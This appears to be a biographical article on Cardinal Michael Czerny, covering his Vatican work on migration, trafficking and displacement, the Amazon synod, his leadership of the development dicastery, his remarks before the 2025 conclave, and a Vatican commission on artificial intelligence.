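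The UN General Assembly endorsed the migration compact on 19 December 2018 by 152 votes to 5, with 12 abstentions. The United States and the Czech Republic, Czerny's country of birth, were among the five countries that voted against it. Auza (2018) welcomed the result on behalf of the Holy See in *Statement of Position by His Excellency Archbishop Bernardito Auza*.

### Guidance on trafficking and displacement

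The section wrote its next two guides mainly for people in the field. For each, it held two consultations with church leaders, scholars and practitioners, drafted a text and sent it to Francis for approval.

The Migrants & Refugees Section published its *Pastoral Orientations on Human Trafficking* on 17 January 2019. Catholic News Agency reported that at the launch Czerny asked how this "ugly, evil, business" operates and stressed the word "business". The guide takes its legal definition of trafficking from a UN protocol agreed in Palermo. Under that definition, trafficking an adult involves an act such as recruiting or transporting someone, a means such as force or deception, and the purpose of exploitation. Trafficking a child requires only the act and the purpose.

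Baggio and Czerny put unusual weight on demand. They argue that public discussion concentrates on traffickers and ignores the people who buy what trafficked workers produce, or who buy sex from them. This is close to the question Czerny had taught activists to ask in Toronto, namely who gains from a situation. From governments they wanted:

- prosecution along the whole chain, from recruiter to consumer, without punishing the victims;
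- consideration of criminal penalties for people who pay for sex with someone who has been trafficked;
- residence permits, psychological help and a livelihood for survivors, with no forced return home;
- use of traffickers' seized money to pay for this support;
- more legal routes for migrants, so that fewer people turn to smugglers who may then sell them on.

They called on local churches to make their services more professional and to cooperate better, especially between the places survivors leave and the places they return to. A footnote acknowledged that the Holy See had not yet joined the Palermo protocol, which 173 states had ratified by then. This weakened the Holy See's position when it asked other governments to do more.

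In April 2019 the section held a conference on putting the guide into practice. Participants at eighteen tables produced 695 proposals, according to the Migrants & Refugees Section's *POHT Conference Report* (2019). This suggests a good deal of interest, but it is more than any small office could follow up.

The second guide, published in May 2020, dealt with people who have fled their homes but not crossed a border. The Migrants & Refugees Section's *Pastoral Orientations on Internally Displaced People* (2020) counts 41.3 million of them at the end of 2018, well above the number of refugees. Refugee law doesn't cover internally displaced people, who remain the responsibility of their own government. That government may be unable to help them or may have driven them out. The section expanded the UN's usual list of causes, such as war and disaster, to include the seizure of land by governments,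 militias and companies for mining, farming or construction.

It asked governments to share their data on displaced people, consult those people about any return, and never send them back against their will. It asked churches to bring displaced Catholics into local parishes while respecting their customs and rites, to work with other faiths, and to stop Catholic agencies competing with one another. At the launch, Amaya Valcárcel of the Jesuit Refugee Service gave the example of Colombia, which had more than 5.5 million internally displaced people. Since the 2016 peace agreement, many Colombians had assumed that the conflict, and therefore the displacement, was over (Holy See Press Office, *Press Conference to present the book “Pastoral Orientations on Internally Displaced People”*, 2020).

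Neither guide was tied to a negotiation, and no government seems to have credited either with a change in its law. In 2021 the section also published guidance on people displaced by climate change. ACMRO's *Pastoral Orientations*, an Australian Catholic collection, lists it alongside the others.

### "It's not a crisis"

In October 2018, as several thousand Central Americans walked towards the United States and President Donald Trump threatened to send troops to the border, Czerny told the magazine America that people should "tone down the hysteria". He described the situation as "a series of mismanagements and poor policies and self-interested manipulations", not a migration crisis. He said the numbers were "not at all that great" and that poorer countries were taking in many of the refugees. He believed things would sort themselves out if officials dealt with people case by case. He found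 it absurd that countries planning to send humans to Mars could not process 1,000 or 10,000 people.

He also argued that rich countries owe both aid and admission, and that sending aid does not excuse them from admitting people. In his view, aid should give people a real chance to stay at home, but those already arriving "on foot or in dinghies" cannot wait for a ten-year development plan.

The figures for Europe that year support him. Frontex's *Number of irregular crossings at Europe’s borders at lowest level* (2019) estimated 150,000 irregular crossings in 2018, 92 per cent below the 2015 peak. That is about three for every ten thousand EU inhabitants. In July, UN migration experts had used almost the same words as Czerny, calling it "a political crisis, not a migrant crisis" in NDTV's *UN View On The European Migrant Crisis?* (2018). He was also right about who carried the burden. UNHCR's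 *Global Trends 2018* (2019) reported that developed regions hosted only 16 per cent of the world's refugees, while the least developed countries hosted a third.

His claim is much weaker "on the total scale", to use his own phrase. The same UN agency, UNHCR, counted 70.8 million displaced people worldwide at the end of 2018, which it called a new high. Its figures on ReliefWeb show that the number of refugees under its mandate had nearly doubled since 2012. The American numbers soon contradicted his claim too. In the twelve months from October 2018, border agents caught about 850,000 people at the southern border, more than twice as many as in the year before.

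Europe's low figure can also be used against his side. The total fell mainly because far fewer people reached Italy by sea, and departures from Libya dropped by 87 per cent. Italy and the EU had been equipping Libya's coast guard to stop the boats, so supporters of tighter borders could say that the numbers were small because their policy worked. Frontex's *Risk Analysis for 2019* (2019) still described the pressure on the EU's borders as relatively high, with Spain now the main point of arrival.

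Many of them were arguing less about numbers than about who decides. In *U.S. Ends Participation in the Global Compact on Migration*, Tillerson (2017) announced that the United States was withdrawing from the talks because the process "could undermine the sovereign right" to enforce its immigration laws. A year later the American mission to the UN said that legal immigration "must start and end with effective national controls over borders", as quoted in iNFOnews' *US intensifies opposition to UN global compact on migration*. Thomas Smolich, director of the Jesuit Refugee Service, replied that the compacts were not binding and took no powers from any state. His reply answers the legal complaint, but not the political worry that a voluntary standard would be used to put pressure on governments.

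Czerny and his opponents agreed that policy had failed, but he thought it offered too few legal ways in, while they thought it let too many people in illegally. The section accepted in its twenty points that every state may control its borders. But neither the points nor Czerny's advice to proceed "family by family" indicates when, if ever, a country has admitted enough people, which a voter worried about housing or schools would reasonably want to know. In December 2021 the Biden administration issued a revised statement on the compact, promising cooperation on "safe, orderly, and humane migration" (United States of America, 2021). The change of president explains this revision better than anything the Vatican wrote.

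### The Amazon synod

On 4 May 2019 Francis made Czerny one of two special secretaries for a synod, or assembly of bishops, on the Amazon region. The other was David Martínez de Aguirre Guinea, a bishop in the Peruvian Amazon. Their work was mostly editorial. They helped the synod's general rapporteur, the Brazilian cardinal Cláudio Hummes, turn three weeks of speeches and group discussions into a text that the bishops could amend and vote on. Before the synod opened, Czerny and Martínez de Aguirre wrote in a Jesuit journal that human and natural life in the region faced "serious and perhaps irreversible destruction".

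The bishops approved the final document on 26 October, voting on each paragraph. They called for the defence of indigenous peoples and their land and proposed a definition of ecological sin, covering acts and omissions that harm the environment. They also asked for an official ministry for women who lead communities and for work on a form of worship suited to Amazonian cultures. The most contested paragraph proposed ordaining respected married men who were already permanent deacons as priests for remote areas where Catholics may wait months or even years for Mass. It passed by 128 votes to 41.

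Critics had attacked the synod before it began. Walter Brandmüller, a retired German cardinal, called its working document heretical. Opponents of the proposal for married priests feared that an exception for the Amazon would weaken priestly celibacy everywhere. Supporters pointed out that Eastern Catholic churches already have married priests, and that celibacy is a rule the Church can change, whereas it teaches that Catholics need the Eucharist. People also quarreled over carved figures of a pregnant woman used in ceremonies around the synod. Some Catholics considered them pagan idols, and activists took several from a church near the Vatican and threw them into the Tiber.

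Czerny defended the assembly's approach at the closing press conference, saying that the Church must learn to embrace cultural differences and stop treating its own habits as "the norm". Asked what the participants meant by synodality, their word for deciding things together, he said that they had known because they were doing it, and wondered whether it mattered if they could put it into words. He gave no definition, which mattered to the critics, who suspected that the process itself was changing how the Church settles doctrine.

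Francis responded in February 2020 with *Querida Amazonia*. He did not take up the proposal on married priests and instead asked bishops to encourage more missionaries to go to the region.

### Bishop and cardinal in two days

Czerny was at a landless workers' centre near São Paulo, preparing for the synod, when Francis announced on 1 September 2019 that he would make him a cardinal. Czerny asked his friends not to fly to Rome. Church law requires a cardinal to be a bishop, although popes have excused some older priests. Czerny was seventy-three, so Francis consecrated him a bishop on 4 October, with Turkson assisting, and made him a cardinal on 5 October, the day before the synod opened.

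The Catholic Register suggested that a cardinal's rank marked the section as a lasting mission of the Church, since Francis had described his own direct control of it as temporary. This is more convincing than the view of Vatican-watchers quoted in the newspaper, who thought Francis wanted to give Czerny the same standing as the heads of other dicasteries. Czerny was an under-secretary, not the head of a dicastery, and Baggio, who held the same post, remained a priest. William Mbugua, a Jesuit who had worked with Czerny in Nairobi, gave a simpler explanation: "The man is a hard worker." Czerny called the appointment "an intensification of the mission".

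He chose a cross made from the wood of a boat that had carried migrants to Lampedusa. Tableau links the cross to both his work and his family's emigration. A few days earlier, on 29 September, Francis had unveiled "Angels Unawares" in St Peter's Square. The bronze, which Czerny had commissioned from the Canadian sculptor Timothy Schmalz, shows a boat crowded with migrants from many periods.

### A book on Francis's social teaching

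In 2021 Czerny and the theologian Christian Barone published *Fraternità segno dei tempi* ("Fraternity, a sign of the times"). They argue that Francis's social teaching, above all his 2020 encyclical *Fratelli tutti* on human fraternity, carries forward the Second Vatican Council of 1962–65. The council had told Catholics to read the "signs of the times", meaning to start with what is happening in the world, judge it by the gospel and then act. Francis had applied the same phrase to migrants and refugees in his message for 2018, so on this reading his concern for them was an application of the council's method rather than a personal enthusiasm.

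The argument supports Francis's method better than it supports particular policies, because two Catholics can read the same signs and still disagree about visa policy. Czerny was also not a detached judge, since he had spent four years applying this teaching under the pope's direct guidance and the Vatican's publishing house issued the book.

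## Head of the Vatican's development department, 2022–2026

The development dicastery began in 2017 with trial statutes and leaders appointed for five years. In mid-2021 Francis set up a commission under Cardinal Blase Cupich, archbishop of Chicago, to evaluate it, and in December Turkson and the other leaders gave up their mandates. On 23 December the Holy See Press Office (2021) announced that Czerny would run the dicastery as interim prefect from 1 January 2022. Sister Alessandra Smerilli, an Italian economist, stayed on as interim secretary, the second-ranking post.

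The announcement thanked Turkson and mentioned no fault. Turkson was 73, and Vatican officials normally offer to resign at 75, an age Czerny had already reached. Catholic World Report (2022) pointed out that no African now headed a Vatican department. At least one African had headed a department at all times since 1977, except for ten months in 2008–09.

On 23 April 2022 Francis confirmed Czerny and Smerilli in their posts, Czerny for five years. Baggio became under-secretary of the whole dicastery, responsible for the Migrants and Refugees Section, according to the Holy See Press Office (2022). In a joint statement published by the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the three promised to carry out the Cupich commission's recommendations. They did not list the recommendations, so it is hard for an outsider to tell how many they carried out.

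### A department arranged in three steps

The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development is tasked with helping the pope and local bishops overcome obstacles to people's development. The obstacles it names include war, human rights violations, humanitarian emergencies, environmental damage, unemployment, lack of health care and forced migration. This remit is broad, but ChurchLeaders' *Following Papal Reforms, Vatican Departments Are Ready to Help Local Bishops* put the full-time staff at only 50.

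In September 2022 Czerny and Smerilli presented a new structure, which Vatican News (2022) described. They divided the staff according to the stages of a piece of work:

- Listening and dialogue: staff stay in direct contact with local churches and find out what troubles people there.
- Research and reflection: others study the problem, using the relevant sciences and Catholic social teaching.
- Communication and restitution: a third group turns the results into something usable and sends them back.

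The dicastery also had an administrative section, Smerilli told Crux (2022). She gave the example of a large pollution problem that a diocese does not treat as a priority. The dicastery would ask the diocese for information, hoping to "turn on a lightbulb" without taking over from the local authority. She said "not all the listening can happen in Rome", so people working in Latin America, Asia and the United States would help.

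"Restitution" here means reporting back, though the word usually means returning something stolen. Czerny told Catholic News Agency that poor people had often shared their worries with visitors who sympathised and then left. He said that if the Church asks people what they fear, "we owe them an answer".

The first two steps are close to the social analysis he had taught in Toronto. But that method ended with collective action, whereas the dicastery hands over its findings and leaves the action to the local church. This respects the bishops' authority but makes the system depend on them. Because the dicastery listens mainly to bishops and the people who work with them, a complaint that a bishop would rather not hear may never reach Rome.

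### Ukraine, Lebanon and the sea

Czerny was still interim prefect when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Francis went to the Russian embassy to plead for peace. In March he sent Czerny and Cardinal Konrad Krajewski, who distributed the pope's charity, to Ukraine with humanitarian aid. The mission involved several trips. According to an Associated Press report in The Independent, Czerny went to Ukraine and its border areas to show solidarity with refugees. The fighting continued, and his visits mattered mainly because they drew attention to the people he met.

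He was still making such visits in February 2025, when he met Syrian refugees at a camp in Lebanon, a country where one person in four is a refugee. In November 2025 Pope Leo XIV, Francis's successor, expanded the dicastery's remit again by setting up the Apostleship of the Sea to coordinate the Church's work with seafarers.

### Remarks before the 2025 conclave

Czerny was on a bus to Pescara for an Easter holiday in April 2025 when his assistant messaged him that Francis had died. He took the next bus back to Rome. Many of the 133 cardinals who would elect the next pope avoided journalists, but he told America magazine that talking to the press was part of his preparation.

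The cardinals' meetings before the vote had become partly an argument about Francis. Beniamino Stella, an Italian cardinal too old to vote, urged the Church to slow the late pope's reforms, according to National Catholic Reporter. Others asked for a pope who would restore unity. Czerny suspected that this meant undoing what Francis had done. He told The New York Times that unity "sounds really good", but "it means reversal" (reposted in Currier, 2025). According to *Early Indications of Cardinals’ Priorities Begin to Emerge*, a critical commentary in The American Spectator, he told CNN that making unity the Church's main objective would lead to uniformity.

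He was milder in *America*, where he said that unity is a gift of the Holy Spirit and "cannot be a strategy", but agreed that the Church should have more of it. This is a reasonable distinction, because an institution can also achieve unity by silencing people. But he was too quick to assume he knew what everyone who used the word wanted, since the appeal was evidently not confined to Francis's opponents. *Conclave voters urged to elect a pope who seeks unity* (Winfield, 2025) reports that on 7 May Giovanni Battista Re, the dean of the College of Cardinals, urged the electors at Mass to find a pope who prizes unity.

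His comments on Africa caused more trouble. In a New York Times article of 4 May, he said, "I can think of some African cardinals — they make me shudder." When the newspaper asked whether conservatives were backing an African pope as a "Trojan horse" for their agenda, he answered "certainly" three times and said this was why it was "so stupid" to say that Africa's time had come.

Pentin (2025), in *Cardinal Czerny Causes Furor With Comments on a Potential African Pope*, called the remarks derisive and discussed them in the context of Africa's opposition to changes in Church practice on homosexuality. Africa's bishops had rejected a 2023 Vatican document that allowed priests to give non-liturgical blessings to same-sex couples. Pentin compared the affair to one in 2014, when the German cardinal Walter Kasper said that Africans should not tell the Western Church too much about what to do. Pentin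 acknowledged that he did not know which cardinals Czerny meant or whether the newspaper had quoted Czerny out of context, and he could not ask because Czerny was taking part in the conclave.

A few days earlier, Czerny had told *America* that it was equally "stupid" to say it was time for an American, an African or a "South Islander". The American Spectator's *Derisive Comments Toward African Cardinals Throw Twist Into Conclave* pointed out the difference between the two interviews. In *America* he argued that a candidate's origin should not matter, while in The New York Times he treated calls for an African pope as a conservative manoeuvre.

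The argument about origin is sound, and at least one African priest more or less shared it. Anthony Akinwale, a Dominican at a Nigerian university, told Pentin that he was not concerned about having an African pope and hoped for the most suitable man from any continent. But there was also a case for an African pope that did not depend on a conservative plot. Robert Barron, an American bishop, said it might be "the African moment" because the Church there was flourishing, and in Nigeria about 94 per cent of Catholics went to Mass. Czerny had lived in Nairobi for eight years, so he probably had particular men in mind. But he named none, and his remark could therefore apply to any African cardinal, including Turkson, his former superior, whom Pentin listed as a possible pope.

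Czerny does not seem to have replied to the criticism. America interviewed him again on 13 May, five days after the cardinals elected Robert Prevost as Leo XIV, but the published interview does not mention the criticism. Leo confirmed him as prefect until further notice. Czerny expected the new pope to be as strong as Francis on social questions but "less activist".

### A Vatican commission on artificial intelligence

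Before the conclave, Czerny had told ABC News (2025) that the next pope would face artificial intelligence (AI), along with wars and the climate crisis. On 3 May 2026, Pope Leo received Czerny in audience and approved an Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Czerny formally established the commission, using a power in Francis's 2022 constitution for the Curia. He recorded the decision in a rescript, a written act setting down what the pope has approved. He signed it on 12 May, and the Vatican published it on 16 May as *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026).

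The commission has seven member institutions. Four are the dicasteries for human development, doctrine, culture and education, and communication. The other three are the pontifical academies for life, of sciences and of social sciences. The head of each institution appoints one representative, and any change in membership needs the pope's approval. The development dicastery coordinates the work for one year. The pope can renew that term before passing the job to another member.

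The coordinator's task is to help the members cooperate and share information about their AI projects, including policies on using AI within the Holy See. The rescript does not mention a budget or any power to make binding rules. The observers are the Secretariat of State, the Secretariat for the Economy and the Governorate, which administers Vatican City. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026) adds that the commission will consult outside experts and support local churches.

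Representatives of all seven members met for the first time on 17 June. Czerny opened with four points: the speed of AI's development, its effect on human dignity, the Church's growing dialogue with technology companies, and the response to Leo's encyclical on AI. The members then described their own work and discussed next steps. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), these might include a survey of existing projects, guidelines for the Holy See's own use of AI, and a website. Even the survey would be useful, because the institutions had been studying AI separately.

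### The address on *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo had published that encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May, and Czerny helped present it. SettimanaNews' *Dossier Intelligenza artificiale* (2026) listed the other speakers as Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who headed the doctrine department, two women scholars, and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Czerny arranged his speech, *Address by His Eminence Cardinal Michael Czerny* (2026), under three headings: ingenuity, consciousness and conscience, and care.

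He began by praising AI as a great human achievement in which people can glimpse their own capacity to abstract, learn and find order. For believers, he said, this points to God, who made human beings in his image. He thought both uncritical enthusiasm and paralysing fear were understandable, because societies had decades to absorb the Industrial Revolution but digital changes can arrive within months. Borrowing the encyclical's image of a construction site, he said that AI could help build a more just society or concentrate power and leave poor people further behind. Its direction depends on human choices and the institutions behind them, and is "not written into the technology itself".

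This rules out fatalism, but it does not specify whose choices count. "Our choices" could mean those of a company training a model, a government or a teenager with a phone, and these have very unequal influence. When Czerny mentioned concentrated power, he came close to his old Toronto question of who gains, but he did not pursue it.

Italian uses one word, *coscienza*, for both consciousness and conscience. Czerny used it to raise the question of whether the most advanced AI systems could have either. He called the question serious and worth further study. He described it as a philosophical question about experience, inner life and freedom, as well as a technical one, and said it "remains open to various interpretations".

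He then turned to the Second Vatican Council, which described conscience as a person's innermost core, where he is alone with God. Czerny called this part of the "unique vocation of the human person". This is hard to reconcile with his openness in the first half of the passage. If conscience is where God addresses a human being, a machine seems unable to have one, whatever philosophers conclude. His openness makes more sense for consciousness, the capacity to experience anything at all, but he did not distinguish conscience from consciousness in this way.

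On care, Czerny linked the encyclical to Francis's warning, in his writings on the environment, that technical power without wisdom turns into domination. He added that the most advanced AI systems need energy infrastructure on a massive scale, so "the digital transition is also an ecological issue". He gave no figures and proposed no limit on energy use. He discussed education at greater length than any other remedy, saying it should teach people to use powerful tools without losing critical judgement or the pleasure of real company.

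### Work and AI

The address mentions work only in passing, as one of the things the Industrial Revolution transformed. This is surprising, since Leo had chosen his name in homage to Leo XIII, the pope associated with Catholic teaching on labour, and had named AI as a new challenge to labour.

In Catholic News Service's *With jobs disappearing, cardinal says he 'rejoiced' at pope's name choice* (2025), Czerny said that society was not "even remotely ready" for the loss of decent jobs and would "keep discarding the workers and applauding AI for its innovations". He regarded AI as only one cause of the losses, along with war, climate change, environmental damage and human rights violations. He told *America* that work was "the central theme today".

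He connected the subject to migration, arguing that closing borders would not help citizens find decent jobs because there are fewer and fewer such jobs. The shortage alone doesn't support that conclusion, since a worker facing it may want fewer competitors. His better argument was that migrants at first tend to take badly paid, unstable work that nobody else wants. He did not estimate how many jobs AI would remove or propose a policy to protect them in either interview.

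### Succession and work since September 2026

On 30 June 2026 Leo named Smerilli to succeed Czerny. She became the second woman to lead a dicastery as prefect, after Sister Simona Brambilla, whom Pope Francis had appointed to head the department for religious life in early 2025. Baggio, by then a cardinal, became pro-prefect alongside her. *Pope Leo XIV Names Nun, Cardinal to Succeed Cardinal Czerny* (Brockhaus, 2026) traces this arrangement to Brambilla's appointment. The Holy See's *Struttura del Dicastero per il Servizio dello Sviluppo Umano Integrale* gives Baggio special responsibility for a higher education centre named after *Laudato si'*. The change took effect on 1 September, a little over four years into Czerny's five-year term.

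He turned eighty on 18 July, so he can no longer vote in a conclave. He remains a cardinal and may still speak at the meetings beforehand, as Stella did in 2025.

He also continued to coordinate the AI commission. The rescript had assigned this task to the dicastery, not to its prefect personally, and Smerilli delegated it to him. Kathpress' *Kardinal mahnt zu strengeren Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz* reported that in October he told the German newspaper Welt am Sonntag that AI needed stricter rules. He asked readers to imagine that people had suddenly received cars without any traffic rules. In reality, cars spread slowly and the rules developed with them, whereas AI is moving much faster. He found it remarkable that the heads of AI companies were themselves warning of the risks, and could think of hardly any precedent except perhaps some nuclear physicists. He was not confident that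 regulation would succeed, given how badly governments had handled climate change. The comparison with cars explains why people feel uneasy, but the Kathpress report gives no example of a rule he would like to see.

On 13 October the American Catholic university Villanova gave him a sustainability medal. In his speech he called on people to discard "our many bad habits", according to the university's *Ceremony & Presentation* (2026). He spoke publicly about AI more in November. On the 19th he told a European forum on AI that the tower of Babel and the rebuilding of Jerusalem were both collective efforts, so people should ask how each was built and with what results, according to El Pregonero's *La IA debe ser un instrumento para lograr el bien común* (2026). Four days later he lectured in Rome on new forms of slavery in the age of AI. Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of ‘new forms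 of slavery’ in AI age* reports that he wanted young people to learn a love of truth, intellectual humility and a desire for peace.

In early December he said the commission was "just getting started". It was meeting about once a month and still preparing its website, according to InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026). In June the members had discussed guidelines for the Holy See alone, but Czerny now hoped to propose guidelines for local churches too, covering their administrators, priests and ordinary members.
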